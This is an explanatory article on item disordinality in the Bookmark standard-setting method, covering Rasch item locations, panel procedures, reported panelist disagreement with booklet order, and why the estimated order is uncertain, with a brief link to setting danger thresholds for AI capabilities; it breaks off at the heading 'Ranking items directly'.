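# Item Disordinality in Bookmark Standard Setting and Its Bearing on Hazardous AI Tasks

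## How an ordered item booklet produces a cut score

The Bookmark method sets a cut score, the score someone needs to pass a test or reach a level such as "proficient". A panel of experts receives the test's items in a booklet, ordered from easiest to hardest by examinees' results. Each panelist marks the place where the items become too hard for a person who only just deserves the level. Item disordinality is panelists' disagreement with that order, as when someone thinks the items on pages 20 and 21 are the wrong way round. The method spread quickly through American school testing, and 31 states had used it by 2003 (Lin, 2006, *The Bookmark Procedure for Setting Cut-Scores and Finalizing Performance Standards*). The same disagreement could arise if biosecurity or cybersecurity experts set a danger threshold on a list of tasks ordered by AI systems' results.

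### The cut score and the older way of setting it

A cut score is the point on a score scale that separates one performance level from the next. *An NCME Instructional Module on Setting Performance Standards* (Cizek, Bunch and Koons, 2004) describes setting one as translating a policy decision into a location on the scale. It notes that a panel usually only recommends a cut score, which a state board of education or a licensing agency can adopt, adjust or reject. Because there is no true value to check a cut score against, people who run these panels look for consistency. MacCann and Stanley (2006) write in *The Use of Rasch Modeling To Improve Standard Setting* that the most important requirement is for the procedure to classify the same type of student as proficient on different occasions, with different tests and different panels.

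In the Angoff method, which dates from 1971, each panelist imagines a group of borderline examinees, who only just belong in the level, and estimates what share of them would answer each item correctly. The sum of a panelist's estimates is that panelist's cut score, and the average across panelists is the panel's. Lewis, Mitzel and Green introduced the Bookmark method in 1996 in response to critics who found the item-by-item estimates tedious and doubted that panelists could make them accurately. Their booklet orders the items by difficulty, based on examinees' results, so a panelist chooses one place in it for each cut score instead of estimating a probability for every item.

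### From answers to item locations

Item response theory (IRT) is a family of statistical models that put the ability of examinees and the difficulty of items on one scale and give the probability of success from the two. The simplest is the Rasch model, which has one number for each person and one for each item:

P = 1/(1 + exp(−(ability − difficulty)))

P is the chance that this person gets this item right, and it depends only on the difference between the person's ability and the item's difficulty. P is 0.5 when the two are equal, about 0.73 when ability is one unit higher, and about 0.27 when it is one unit lower. The units are logits, short for log-odds. Most estimates fall between −4 and +4, with zero set arbitrarily at the average difficulty of the items. To calibrate a test, software estimates every ability and every difficulty from a table of right and wrong answers, with students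 in rows and items in columns. MacCann and Stanley did this for a 50-item mathematics test in New South Wales, using a random sample of 10,000 of the roughly 78,000 students who sit it.

A difficulty is not yet a place in the booklet. The people who build the booklet first choose a response probability (RP), the chance of success that will count as being able to do an item. They then work out the ability at which an examinee has exactly that chance on each item, and this ability is the item location. Under the Rasch model the sum is short:

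item location = difficulty + ln(RP/(1 − RP))

With an RP of two-thirds, the added term is ln 2, or 0.693. Cizek and colleagues use 0.67 and get 0.708. Either value moves every item up by the same amount, and the Rasch order stays the same whatever the RP. Under richer models, a different RP can make some items swap places. The usual argument for 0.67 is that a correct answer carries the most information about an examinee at that point. *Some Problems With the Analytical Argument in Support of RP67* disputes this and calls the formula behind it incorrect, but 0.67 remains the common choice.

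Some of those richer models give each item a second number, its discrimination, which measures how steeply the chance of success rises with ability. When discrimination is low, an examinee needs a larger increase in ability to go from a 0.5 chance of success to 0.67, so two items with the same difficulty can have different locations. MacCann and Stanley sort the booklet by location, while Cizek and colleagues tell readers to sort by difficulty whichever model they use. Both methods give the same order for a Rasch booklet.

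### The booklet and the question

The ordered item booklet has one item per page. A question worth several marks appears once for each score point, placed according to the ability at which an examinee has the chosen chance of earning that score or better. In one booklet that Cizek and colleagues reproduce, a three-mark question appears on pages 29, 40 and 47. A separate form lists the items in the same order and, as Lin describes it, has space for each panelist to note what an item measures and why it is harder than the ones before it.

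Here are four neighboring items from the New South Wales booklet. The last column applies the Rasch formula to an examinee whose ability is 1.834, the location of item 9.

| Item | Task | Difficulty | Item location (RP 2/3) | Equivalent total score out of 50 | Chance of success at ability 1.834 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | A short calculation | 1.141 | 1.834 | 40.4 | 0.67 |
| 17 | A driver's weekly allowance at 25 cents per kilometre | 1.561 | 2.254 | 42.8 | 0.57 |
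| 26 | An equation to solve for X | 1.630 | 2.323 | 43.1 | 0.55 |
| 12 | A boy's age when his grandmother retired | 1.702 | 2.395 | 43.5 | 0.53 |

For each page, the panelist asks whether a borderline examinee is likely to get the item right, meaning a chance of at least 0.67. The panelist turns pages until the answer is no and places the bookmark at that item. In MacCann and Stanley's illustration, the bookmark is between items 9 and 17.

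*A further trial of a bookmark approach to grading objective tests*, which used a GCSE science module (a British school examination), found that outcomes varied between panelists and suggested that they may not all have understood a 67% probability of success in the same way. Dawber and Lewis, whose 2002 study Lin cites, had concluded that panelists interpreted the 0.67 criterion correctly.

A panelist uses one bookmark to judge every item in the booklet. By putting it between items 9 and 17, she claims that the borderline examinee has at least a 0.67 chance of success on every earlier item and a lower chance on every later one. The Rasch model always allows such a place, though it may be at the very front or back, because the chance of success at any given ability falls as the items get harder. The panelist's own estimates may not fall steadily. Suppose she puts the examinee's chances on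 five successive pages at 0.80, 0.70, 0.55, 0.75 and 0.50. If she places the bookmark before the third page, the fourth item falls after it even though she thinks the examinee can do that item. If she places it before the fifth page, she credits the examinee with the third item, which she thinks is too hard. Neither placement matches her judgments, so the task makes sense only if the items before the bookmark look easier to her than the items after it.

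Cizek and colleagues compare the task to a psychophysics experiment in which a stimulus changes gradually and the subject notes when the change becomes noticeable. They say panelists begin knowing that each item will be at least as hard as the one before. The comparison suits a panelist who believes this. But the steps can be very small. Items 26 and 12 are 0.07 logits apart, a difference of about two percentage points in the chance of success. A teacher who has just spent a month on travel allowances could easily see item 17 as the easiest of the four.

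### Three rounds

Lin describes the standard procedure for the meeting. The panel has at least 18 members, and preferably 24, who work in groups of five to seven, each with a leader who keeps the discussion on task. The panelists take the test, review the scoring rules, and study the performance level descriptors, which are written statements of what people at each level know and can do. Then they place bookmarks, usually three times.

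- **Round 1.** Each group talks through what every item measures and what makes it harder than the item before. Every panelist then places a bookmark alone, one for each cut score.
- **Round 2.** Panelists mark in their own booklets where everyone else in the group stopped, so that a group of six has six markers for each cut score. They discuss the items between the first marker and the last, and each panelist decides again alone. The median is the group's recommendation.
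- **Round 3.** The whole panel sees impact data, meaning the percentage of examinees who would land in each level under the groups' recommendations. After a joint discussion every panelist places a final bookmark, and the median over the panel settles the result.

Bookmarks differ most in the first round. Lin reports that the spread shrinks a good deal in the second round and stays about the same in the third. In *Setting a standard for low reading proficiency*, Feseker, Gnambs and Artelt (2021) describe the same sequence for a German study of low literacy, with impact data at the start of the third round. They note that panels use either the mean or the median. MacCann and Stanley take the mean of the panelists' item locations.

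### Reading off the number

In Lin's account, the cut score is the location of the item immediately before the final bookmark, the last item on which the borderline examinee is supposed to have a 0.67 probability of success. In the New South Wales example, that location is 1.834 logits, or about 40 marks out of 50. Testing programs often convert the result to a scale that is easier to read, such as one with a mean of 500 and a standard deviation of 100.

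*Reconsidering the Cut Score of Korean National Medical Licensing Examination* describes a different rule. When Korea first used the method in 2002, to identify third-year elementary pupils who lacked basic competency, the panel took the score of the marked item itself as the cut score. If the marked item is the one after the bookmark, that rule would change the cut score in the New South Wales example to 2.254 logits, or 42.8 marks. The bookmark's position alone doesn't establish which rule is right, because an examinee anywhere between 1.834 and 2.254 logits clears item 9 and falls short on item 17.

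In a worked example from a module by Cizek and colleagues, twelve panelists set the lowest cut score on a British reading test for 11-year-olds. Seven chose the item on page 6 (location −1.517), three chose page 5 (−1.492) and two chose page 2 (−2.352). The median is −1.517. The module uses the mean and prints it as −1.594, although the twelve values in its table average −1.65. The printed figure corresponds to a raw score of 15.25 out of 50, even though no panelist went past page 6, because the cut score is an ability level and someone at that level also earns marks on later items, though less reliably.

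Page 6 has a lower location than page 5. The booklet orders items by difficulty, and the item on page 6 is slightly more difficult but discriminates better, so an examinee needs a little less ability to reach a 0.67 probability of success on it. The seven panelists who went one page further than their three colleagues therefore set a lower cut score, though by only 0.025 logits. A panelist could reasonably have objected to the order of those two pages.

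### Two forms of item disordinality

The usual definition of item disordinality, which Lin quotes from a 2001 paper by Skaggs and Tessema, is "the disagreement among judges on the ordering of the items in the booklet", where the judges are the panelists. Read literally, this covers only panelists who disagree with one another. But Lin's own example is an Alaskan survey that recorded whether panelists agreed with the booklet's order, so the term also has to cover disagreement with the booklet.

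A panelist's judged order, the order of difficulty as the panelist perceives it, may not match the empirical order, which is estimated from examinees' results. Panelists' judged orders can also differ from one another. If two panelists hold different orders, at least one of them must disagree with the booklet, since the booklet has only one order. But panelists who agree with one another can still all disagree with the booklet. Six mathematics teachers, for example, might all think the travel allowance item easier than the calculation on the page before it. Their bookmarks might even sit on the same page, so a facilitator who looked only at the spread of the bookmarks would not notice the mismatch.

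## What panels have reported about items out of order

The evidence for item disordinality comes from what panelists have said in meetings, written on survey forms or told interviewers afterwards, because their bookmarks do not show whether they accepted the booklet's order.

The oldest report is a 1997 conference paper by Lewis and Green, two of the method's developers. According to Lin, they called item disordinality an outstanding issue in virtually all applications of the method. They said it arises because panelists work with different local curricula and because panelists may be unable to estimate item difficulty accurately. When curricula differ, panelists can disagree with the item order without anyone being mistaken. If one district teaches percentages a year earlier than the rest of the state, its teachers may be right that their students find a percentage item easy, and the item's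 place in the booklet may still be right for the state as a whole.

The Bookmark method was still new when the "virtually all" claim appeared in 1997. Lewis, Green and three colleagues wrote in 1998 that the test publisher CTB/McGraw-Hill first used it in 1995, on its own TerraNova test, and that 18 states or districts used it between 1996 and 1998. (CTB/McGraw-Hill's *Oregon English Language Proficiency Assessments Preliminary Technical Report for Bookmark Standard Setting* (2007) reprints their paper.) The 1997 claim can therefore cover TerraNova and at most those 18 clients, though one client could have convened many panels. Lin mentions a single study with 20 panels, covering three subjects in grades 3 to 10. Lin doesn't say how many panelists objected, or to how many items.

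### Contradictions in earlier methods

The developers encountered the problem before they created the Bookmark method. Their 1998 paper describes two earlier procedures in which panelists also went through the items in order of location but judged each item separately.

Maryland used the first of these in 1993 for its school assessment program. Panelists compared each item with written descriptions of the performance levels and labeled it as clearly level 1, clearly level 2 or borderline. Where a run of level 1 items was followed by a run of level 2 items, the locations of the items in the two runs determined the initial cut score. Some panelists assigned items to a lower level than items that came earlier in the order.

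Lewis and Mitzel devised the second procedure in 1995. For every item, panelists said whether a barely proficient student should have a chance of success above, below or equal to 0.5. Each item's location was the ability at which a student has a 0.5 chance of success, leaving guessing aside, and the cut score was the average location of the items in the "equal" group. A student with a better than even chance on an item located at 1.2 has an ability above 1.2, so they must have a better than even chance on an item located at 0.8. Panelists also contradicted this order, putting the student's chance above 0.5 on one item and below 0.5 on an item with a lower location.

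The 1998 paper doesn't say how often either kind of contradiction occurred. It suggests that the contradictions arose partly because the locations come from what students do know, while the panelists were judging what students should know. It also says the developers designed the Bookmark method to remove the inconsistency by asking for one judgment per cut score instead of one per item.

That change removes the contradiction from the results, but the panelists may still disagree with the order. A panelist who would have called page 25 too hard and page 30 easy enough now gives only one page number, and nobody can recover the two opinions from it. The form on which panelists explain why each item is harder than the ones before it doesn't help much either, because a panelist who thinks an item is easier has to invent a reason, leave the space blank or raise the matter aloud.

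### Two studies by Skaggs

Skaggs and Tessema presented a paper on the problem, *Item disordinality with the bookmark standard setting procedure*, at the 2001 annual meeting of the National Council on Measurement in Education. Lin's brief account of it gives the usual definition of item disordinality and one result, that discussion among the panelists did not completely resolve their disagreements about order. So at least some of the objections were more than first impressions. Lin doesn't name the test or give the size of the panel, the number of items or the number in dispute.

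In a second study in 2007, Skaggs connected the disagreement to particular items. He reanalyzed data from a Bookmark panel for a passage-based test, in which students read a text and then answer several questions about it. The booklet followed the Rasch order, but the panel's subject-matter experts disagreed about the correct order of the items. The descriptions of the passing standard drew on the difficulty of the passages as well as the items.

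Passages also cause a statistical problem. The Rasch model assumes that, among students of the same ability, success on one item gives no further information about success on another. But a student who knows about beekeeping will do better on all five questions about a beekeeping text. This is called local item dependence, and Skaggs noted it within the passages. The experts may therefore have been objecting to an order produced by the wrong model.

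He recalculated the item locations under two other models. The three-parameter model gives each item its own discrimination and allowance for guessing. The bifactor model separates a general ability, which affects every item, from more specific ones, which in a test like this can represent the separate passages. If the Rasch model had caused the complaints, the items that changed places when he replaced it should have been the disputed ones.

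The order was very similar under all three models once he excluded items that were both very difficult and poor at discriminating between students. Some items moved more than others, but they were not the ones the experts had disagreed about most, so the choice of model did not account for the disagreement on this test. The experts may still have been right, because all three models used the same students' answers, and those students may have differed from the ones the experts had in mind. The result suggests that a testing program shouldn't count on a more elaborate model to settle such disputes.

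### The Alaska survey

CTB/McGraw-Hill's 2001 technical report on Alaska's high school graduation exam, which Lin cites, includes a survey question about the order of the items. Fifteen percent of panelists generally or somewhat disagreed with the order, and another 14% were neutral. If everyone answered, the remaining 71% agreed to some degree.

This question was about the whole booklet, so the answers don't show which items a panelist disputed, how many there were, or how far each seemed to be from its proper place. They also don't show whether the panelists who disagreed objected to the same items. Two people who both ticked "somewhat disagree" might have wanted to move the same page in opposite directions.

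The 15% could also be lower than the share of panelists who disputed any part of the order. A booklet of 50 items contains 1,225 pairs. A panelist who would reverse 12 of them disputes about 1% of the order, and could reasonably tick either "agree" or "disagree". Her answer on the form would be the same whether those pairs are all next to the place where she wants to put her bookmark, where they matter a good deal to her decision, or all in the first ten pages, where they may not matter at all.

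Surveys of this kind also can't separate panelists who never objected from those who objected at first and then changed their minds. Lin describes these surveys as exit surveys, which panelists fill in after the standard setting. By then they have discussed at length why each item is harder than the last, and some may have dropped their objections, for good reasons or because everyone else seemed content.

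Of the same panelists, 81% were satisfied or very satisfied with their group's bookmarks, and 88% said they would defend the cut scores. Twenty-nine percent did not endorse the item order, but only 12% did not say they would defend the cut scores. Assuming the same people answered both questions, at least 17% said they would defend cut scores that came from an order they hadn't endorsed. Satisfaction with a cut score is therefore poor evidence that panelists accept the booklet.

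### Unprompted comments from a science panel

In an English trial, panelists brought up the order of the items themselves when they had a chance to comment on the task. Diana Fowles reported the trial in *A further trial of a bookmark approach to grading objective tests*, written for the examination board AQA. The test was a GCSE science module on metals, with a Foundation tier for weaker candidates and a Higher tier for stronger ones. Each tier had 36 items, 18 of them shared, for a total of 54 different items. AQA applied the Rasch model to random samples of about 5,000 candidates per tier and combined the results into one booklet for eight panelists.

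Two of the seven comments in the paper are complaints about the item order. In one, a panelist wrote that the order "is not always as you would expect". In the other, a panelist wrote that some later items needed only fairly low-level recall while some earlier ones needed more processing, and that a question about a graph demanded more than remembering that sodium floats on water. The same panelist noticed that the four parts of a matching question did not appear in increasing order of difficulty.

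This panelist seems to have ranked the items by the kind of thinking they require, while the Rasch order ranks them by how many candidates got them right. Many teenagers can read a graph without having learned how sodium reacts with water, so the two rankings can differ even when nobody has made an error. The developers suspected a similar mismatch in Maryland, between what panelists thought students should know and what students did know.

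Fowles thought the design of the test might partly explain the surprises. In the matching questions, candidates put four words in four positions, so anyone who places three correctly automatically gets the fourth right. These questions made up 24 of the 54 items.

AQA had also removed four of the most doubtful items from the booklet before the panel saw it, which left 50. These four were among the 18 items shared by the two tiers, but their difficulty differed markedly between tiers, so no single position was right for both groups of candidates. If they had stayed in, a panelist who mostly taught Foundation classes and one who mostly taught Higher classes could each have had good grounds to dispute where those items were placed.

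Eight people are too few to estimate a rate, and those who didn't mention the order may still have found it odd but thought other things more worth writing down. One of the other comments, for example, was about how hard it is to picture a 67% chance of success.

### Interviews and other state surveys

Researchers have occasionally asked panelists in more depth what they were thinking. Katz (2019) reviews this work in *Standard Setting Panelist Cognition* and finds little of it. A journal published several such studies in a 2005 special issue, but only a few followed. Katz's review covers panels in general, not just Bookmark panels.

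Hein and Skaggs used focus groups in two of the later studies, published in 2009 and 2010. Katz reports that they and another researcher, Papageorgiou, documented difficulties at several steps of the process. His two examples are the wording of the performance descriptions and the task of imagining a group of barely qualified students. He doesn't mention item order, but his summary is only a couple of sentences long, so the omission isn't evidence that the panelists accepted the order they saw.

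The 2005 studies used different methods. McGinty took notes during panel discussions and listed the most common difficulties. Skorupski and Hambleton gave panelists questionnaires at several points in the meeting to follow changes in understanding and confidence. Ferdous and Plake held focus groups and compared panelists who had set high, medium and low cut scores. McGinty's finding is the most relevant to item order. Panelists were confused about when to take a policy view of how test takers should perform and when to predict how they would perform. A panelist who slips from prediction to policy may start to think an item belongs earlier in the booklet because every student ought to know it.

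Katz doubts that any of these methods can explain a panelist's judgment, because people can only describe the mental steps they are aware of. This is no reason to discount a panelist who tells an interviewer that pages 20 and 21 are in the wrong order, since she is reporting an opinion she knows she holds. But interviews and surveys would miss a panelist who hesitates at page 21, goes back two pages and settles on a bookmark without ever forming the thought that the order is wrong.

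Other state reports include survey results on different questions. All 14 of the Oregon panelists in 2007 said they understood how to place their bookmarks, and 11 were confident that the procedure had produced valid standards. Data Recognition Corporation's *Reading Grade 3 Standard Setting Report* describes a South Carolina panel of February 2017, with 25 members and a booklet of 49 reading items. Asked how useful the ordered booklet was, 24 panelists chose "very useful" and one chose "useful". A panelist could find the booklet very useful and still think that several items were out of order.

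The South Carolina report prints the difficulty of every item, which shows how small a difference a dispute over item order can involve. The nine items on pages 8 to 16 range from −1.331 to −1.134 logits. A student with about an even chance of answering these items correctly would be roughly five percentage points more likely to get the easiest one right than the hardest. The items on pages 11 and 12 are 0.002 logits apart. After the first round, the median of the five tables' recommendations was page 12, in the middle of this range. Later in the list, two items are slightly out of order, with the item on page 44 (0.9004) easier than the one on page 43 (0.9018).

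### How common and how large the disagreement is

Most Bookmark panels probably include someone who disputes the order. Lewis and Green, who helped invent the method, acknowledged this flaw. The Alaska figure also supports it. If each panelist independently had a 15% chance of disagreeing with the order overall, about 95% of 18-member panels would include at least one who did. "Virtually all applications" is therefore a weaker claim than it sounds, because it could be true even if six panelists in seven accepted the order.

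The share of panelists who object is much less certain. Alaska's 15% comes from one general question about one exam, and the company that reported it had also developed the method. Skaggs and AQA did not develop the method, and their panels disputed the order too, but a researcher who writes about item disordinality is likely to pick a panel where it occurred. There is little other evidence. Lin observed in 2006 that the developers and their colleagues had produced most of the publications on the method. In *An Experimental Study of the Internal Consistency of Judgments*, Clauser, Baldwin and colleagues (2017) were still surprised by how rarely anyone had published evidence on whether Bookmark judgments are internally consistent.

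Neither the Alaska percentages nor the English comments show how far a disputed item was from where the panelist would have put it. Where items are as tightly packed as in South Carolina, a panelist could object to the order of a dozen neighboring pairs over differences too small to affect the result. The complaint about the graph and the sodium seems different because it compares later items in the booklet with earlier ones. A survey form like Alaska's would not distinguish between the two kinds of objection.

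## Why the empirical order can itself be uncertain

A panelist who thinks two pages of the booklet are in the wrong order may be right. The order is an estimate, and it depends on the response probability, the statistical model, the examinees who happened to take the test, and what their teachers had covered.

### Two items that change places

When items differ in discrimination, the formula for an item's location becomes

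item location = b + ln(RP/(1 − RP))/a

where b is the item's difficulty and a is its discrimination.

Suppose item A has a = 0.5 and b = 0, and item B has a = 2 and b = 0.4. At an RP of 0.50 the logarithm is zero, so each item's location equals its difficulty and A comes first (0 against 0.4). At an RP of two-thirds the logarithm is 0.693. Dividing it by a moves A up by 1.39 and B up by 0.35, so B now comes first (0.75 against 1.39).

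| Ability | Chance of success on A | Chance of success on B |
|---|---|---|
| −1 | 0.38 | 0.06 |
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.31 |
| 0.53 | 0.57 | 0.57 |
| 1 | 0.62 | 0.77 |
| 2 | 0.73 | 0.96 |

The two curves cross at an ability of 0.53. Item A is easier for examinees below that point and item B is easier for those above it, so the two items have no single order of difficulty that holds for all examinees.

With an RP of two-thirds, the booklet puts B before A. This is the right order for the question panelists are supposed to answer, because anyone with a two-thirds chance on A has at least that chance on B. But a panelist might picture a borderline examinee with an ability of 0 and ask which item that person would find easier. She would correctly answer A and think the booklet was wrong.

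Kolstad (2018), in *The Basis of Scale Anchoring in Item Mapping*, says that items "have no unique ordering". He was writing for the board that oversees the National Assessment of Educational Progress (NAEP), a survey of what American students know. In one of his illustrations, two items are 30 points apart on the score scale at an RP of 0.50 and 53 points apart at 0.65, because the harder one discriminates less well. He objects that a high RP sets a stiffer standard for items that discriminate poorly, when these items should count for less because they are less closely related to ability.

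The choice of response probability (RP) has often been practical. According to Kolstad, NAEP used 0.80 for its reading test in the 1980s. When too few mathematics items reached the top level in 1986, the staff used 0.65, the midpoint between 0.80 and 0.50. The board later lowered the RP to 0.50 for its sample items, again because it found too few at the highest level. These choices were unrelated to which items were harder, but each change could have reordered items that differed in discrimination.

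In a 2004 study, Beretvas compared the item orders produced by RPs of 1/2, 2/3 and 4/5, and Lin reports that the correlations between pairs of orders ranged from 0.93 to 0.99. A rank correlation can be this high even when many items change places, because it depends on the square of the number of places each item moves, so swaps between neighbors hardly affect it. Swapping pages 1 and 2 of a 50-item booklet, then pages 3 and 4, and so on to the end, would put every item on the wrong page but still give a rank correlation of 0.998. If Beretvas's figures are rank correlations, then in a booklet of that length 0.99 corresponds to a typical move of about two pages, and 0.93 to a move of more than five.

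### Why Rasch items never cross

Changing the RP can't reorder a Rasch booklet, because all Rasch items have the same discrimination. Equal discrimination also keeps the log-odds gap between two items the same at every ability level, so an item that is harder than another at one level is harder at all of them. Madison, Wind and colleagues (2023) call this invariant item ordering in *A One-Parameter Diagnostic Classification Model with Familiar Measurement Properties*.

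This property comes from the model, and real items may not have it. Madison and colleagues fitted two models to the answers of 873 middle school students on a nine-item test of mathematical problem solving. Both models classify students as proficient or non-proficient instead of placing them on a continuous scale. In the model that resembles Rasch, being proficient raises the log-odds of success by the same amount on every item, so the items necessarily came out in the same order for both groups. The other model lets the increase differ from item to item, and under it item 6 was harder than item 1 for non-proficient students but easier for proficient students.

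One crossing in one sample could be partly due to chance. But the same answers gave a single order under one model and two orders under the other, so a Rasch booklet may have a single order only because the model cannot represent crossings. Madison and colleagues note that several testing programs use the Rasch model even though richer models are known to fit better. They suggest that the programs choose it for other properties, such as being able to estimate a student's ability from the total score alone, and may lose little in fit.

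Questions worth several marks are harder to order, because each has more than one difficulty. *What is an Ordinal Latent Trait Model?* (2019) discusses the sequential Rasch model, in which an examinee works through a question step by step. That model gives a consistent order for the questions' first steps but doesn't guarantee one for whole questions. The Bookmark booklet partly avoids the problem by giving each score point its own page.

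### Sampling error

Even if the model is right, a different sample of examinees would give slightly different difficulty estimates. The standard error measures how much an estimate typically varies from sample to sample. Suppose two items are really 0.15 logits apart and each estimate has a standard error of 0.10. If the errors are independent and normally distributed, the standard error of the difference is √(0.10² + 0.10²), or about 0.141. The true gap is 1.06 times that, so the sample has about a 14% chance of putting the items in the wrong order.

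A standard error of 0.10 is not unusually large. *Sample Size and Item Calibration Stability* (Linacre, 1994) gives a rule that the standard error of a Rasch item's estimated difficulty lies between 2/√N and 3/√N, where N is the number of examinees. It is closer to 2/√N when about half the examinees answer correctly. By this rule, a standard error of 0.10 requires 400 to 900 examinees, and one of 0.03 requires roughly 4,400 to 10,000. If the examinees were a few dozen AI systems, the errors would be far larger.

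The table applies the same calculation to gaps from the booklets described earlier. The standard errors are assumed, not taken from those tests.

| True gap between two items | Chance of the wrong order, standard error 0.10 | Chance of the wrong order, standard error 0.03 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.15 logits (the example above) | 14% | under 0.1% |
| 0.072 (items 26 and 12, New South Wales) | 31% | 4% |
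| 0.025 (average gap on pages 8 to 16, South Carolina) | 43% | 28% |
| 0.002 (pages 11 and 12, South Carolina) | 49% | 48% |

In both columns, the chance that the last pair is in the wrong order is close to 50%. By Linacre's rule, it would take more than five million examinees to bring that chance below 5%. If a panelist objects to the order of those two pages, there is therefore no good evidence for or against her objection.

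These chances are probably too low, because they count only random error. Linacre writes that no item has a difficulty stable to within 0.1 logits, and that ±0.3 is the best one can expect for most variables. If ±0.3 is a 95% range, the standard error is about 0.15, and the chance of misordering two items 0.15 logits apart rises from 14% to 24%. For questions worth several marks, *The effect of sample size on item parameter estimation* found that the actual errors in data from a high-stakes test can be substantially larger than the model's standard errors.

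Some testing programs do much better. Bond (2008), in *Invariance and Item Stability*, cites a long-term study of items from the American testing organization NWEA, in which over 99% of expected changes were too small to detect. But Bond describes NWEA's results as "beyond anything achieved anywhere else in the human sciences", so they are a poor guide to ordinary state tests. When an item's difficulty does change noticeably, Wright (1993), in *Anchoring & Standard-Errors*, says the cause is more often something substantive about the item than chance in the examinees' responses. A larger sample won't correct that kind of change.

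### Passages, guesses and wrong keys

When several questions share a reading passage, the difficulty of the text affects all of them. A simple question about a hard text can come after a demanding question about an easy one, and a panelist who looks mainly at the questions will think the order is wrong. Local item dependence within a passage can also distort the estimates of discrimination. If an item's true discrimination is 1 but the analysis estimates it at 0.8, its location at an RP of two-thirds rises by 0.17 logits. That could move the item several pages, although when Skaggs reanalyzed a passage-based test, accounting for the passages left the order much the same.

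The order of a multiple-choice item and a written item can depend on whether the analyst counts guessing. Suppose both have a discrimination of 1, the multiple-choice item has a difficulty of 0 and the written item has a difficulty of −0.2. An examinee who doesn't know the answer to the multiple-choice item still has a 0.25 chance of guessing it. If guesses count, examinees reach a two-thirds chance of answering correctly at an ability of 0.22 on the multiple-choice item and 0.49 on the written item, so the multiple-choice item comes first. If the analyst removes guessing, the multiple-choice item moves to 0.69 and the written item comes first.

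The Bookmark method's developers remove the effect of guessing from item locations because, as Lin explains, they want panelists to judge what a student should know, not what a student might get by guessing. At the multiple-choice item's location of 0.69, an examinee has a 0.75 chance of being marked right, because some who don't know the answer guess it. A panelist's memory of how her students do on multiple-choice tests includes their lucky guesses, so she may reasonably think that such items come too late in the booklet.

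Kolstad warns that an item's difficulty can depend on how well its wrong options attract examinees, so it may not match experts' view of the thinking the item requires. For example, a question about a simple fact can be hard because one wrong answer is very tempting. Its place in the booklet is then correct, since examinees do get it wrong, but a panelist who considers only the knowledge involved won't see why it is there.

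A miskeyed item, by contrast, is in the wrong place in the booklet. Suppose 80% of examinees choose the correct answer, B, and 8% choose C, but the scoring key lists C. The item's recorded success rate is then 8% instead of 80%. For examinees of the same ability, this raises its estimated difficulty by 3.8 logits, almost half of the range in which most estimates fall. The error moves an easy question to the back of the booklet, and changing the model or RP will not fix it. Analysts can usually catch such an item because strong examinees do worse on it than weak ones. If they miss it, a panelist who says the page is badly out of place is right, and the booklet needs correcting.

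### Right for the state, wrong for the classroom

An item's place in the booklet also depends on what students have been taught. Lin points out that if students haven't learned the skills an item needs, more of them get it wrong and it moves toward the back. Panelists are then more likely to place their bookmarks before it, and the content may drop out of what students must master. Lin considers this a strength of the method because the cut score reflects the instruction students received. But a panelist who thinks schools should have taught the material may see the item as too far back.

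The problem is greater when teaching varies within the tested population, as with the district that teaches percentages a year early. Suppose that across the state a graph item has a difficulty of 0.2 logits and a percentage item 0.5. In that district, the percentage item is 0.6 logits easier for students of the same ability, so its difficulty there is −0.1 and it should come before the graph item. If the district has 5% of the state's examinees, its students lower the statewide estimate by only about 0.03 logits. The booklet therefore still puts the graph item first, which is correct for the state as a whole but not for that district.

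Psychometricians call this differential item functioning. *Differential Item Functioning* (Wallin and Huang, 2026) defines it as a difference between groups in how people of the same ability respond to an item. A group that is weaker overall doesn't necessarily show it. Under the Rasch model, such a group may find every item harder by the same amount, which leaves the order of the items unchanged.

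Analysts often cannot tell from the answers alone which items have changed in difficulty between groups. In an example from Wallin and Huang, the last two of five Rasch items are easier for one group, by 0.6 and 0.8 logits. An analyst who wrongly assumes that the fifth item works the same way in both groups will overestimate that group's ability by 0.8 logits. The analyst will also conclude that the first three items are 0.8 logits harder for that group and the fourth is 0.2 logits harder. This account fits the answers as well as the true one does, but in both accounts the fifth item has become 0.8 logits easier relative to the first.

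A dispute about order concerns only these relative positions. An analyst could therefore establish that the graph and percentage items change places in the district without knowing whether its teaching made one easier or the other harder. The analyst can check by estimating the difficulties again from the district's students alone. With 300 students, Linacre's rule gives a standard error of about 0.16 to 0.24 logits for the difference between two items. A shift of 0.6 logits would probably show up, but one of 0.15 would not.

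The check also requires a record of who was taught what. Wallin and Huang describe models that infer hidden groups from the pattern of answers, but an analyst still needs outside information to identify those groups. Without that information, the best available source may be a teacher who says that her students find percentages easy. Even if she is right about her students, that would not justify reordering the booklet, because the cut score will apply to the whole state.

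## How accurately experts judge difficulty

Researchers have compared many expert judgments of item difficulty with examinees' results. Experts usually do better than chance, but on many tests they would still put a quarter or more of all item pairs in the wrong order.

### Estimates of success rates

In *Teachers' Ability To Estimate Item Difficulty*, Impara and Plake (1998) gave their panelists favorable conditions by asking 26 sixth-grade teachers to estimate how their own students, 724 in all, would do on each item of a 50-item science test used across the district. The teachers made separate estimates for all their students and for a borderline group. Neither set was very accurate, and the estimates were less accurate for the borderline group, which is the one that matters for a cut score.

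Experts can misjudge success rates and still rank items correctly by difficulty. A teacher who overestimates the success rate on every item by ten percentage points still puts the items in the right order. Some researchers in the 1990s thought this was typical, and that experts judged relative difficulty well but absolute difficulty poorly.

One common error in Angoff ratings mostly affects the levels of the ratings. *A Method for Detecting Regression of Hard and Easy Item Angoff Ratings* (Wyse and Babcock, 2019) reports that panelists often pull their ratings toward the middle of the probability scale, so they expect too much success on hard items and too little on easy ones. In one real data set, nearly all panelists improved on older measures of rating quality between the first and second rounds, but some still seemed to be pulling their ratings toward the middle after feedback.

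The New South Wales mathematics test shows a similar pattern. MacCann and Stanley report the average ratings that six experienced teachers gave its first 25 items for students who barely qualify for the top band. On each of the six hardest items, the teachers expected more success than the Rasch model predicts at their own cut score. On item 11, for example, they expected 0.73, while the model predicts 0.60. On item 8, an easy one, they expected 0.87, while the model predicts 0.95.

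If a panelist pulls every rating toward 0.5 by the same proportion, the items stay in the same order. Ratings of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.2 might become 0.7, 0.55 and 0.35, which still run from easiest to hardest. But the gaps between the items are now half as wide, so a smaller error in one rating can put two items in the wrong order.

### Ranking items directly

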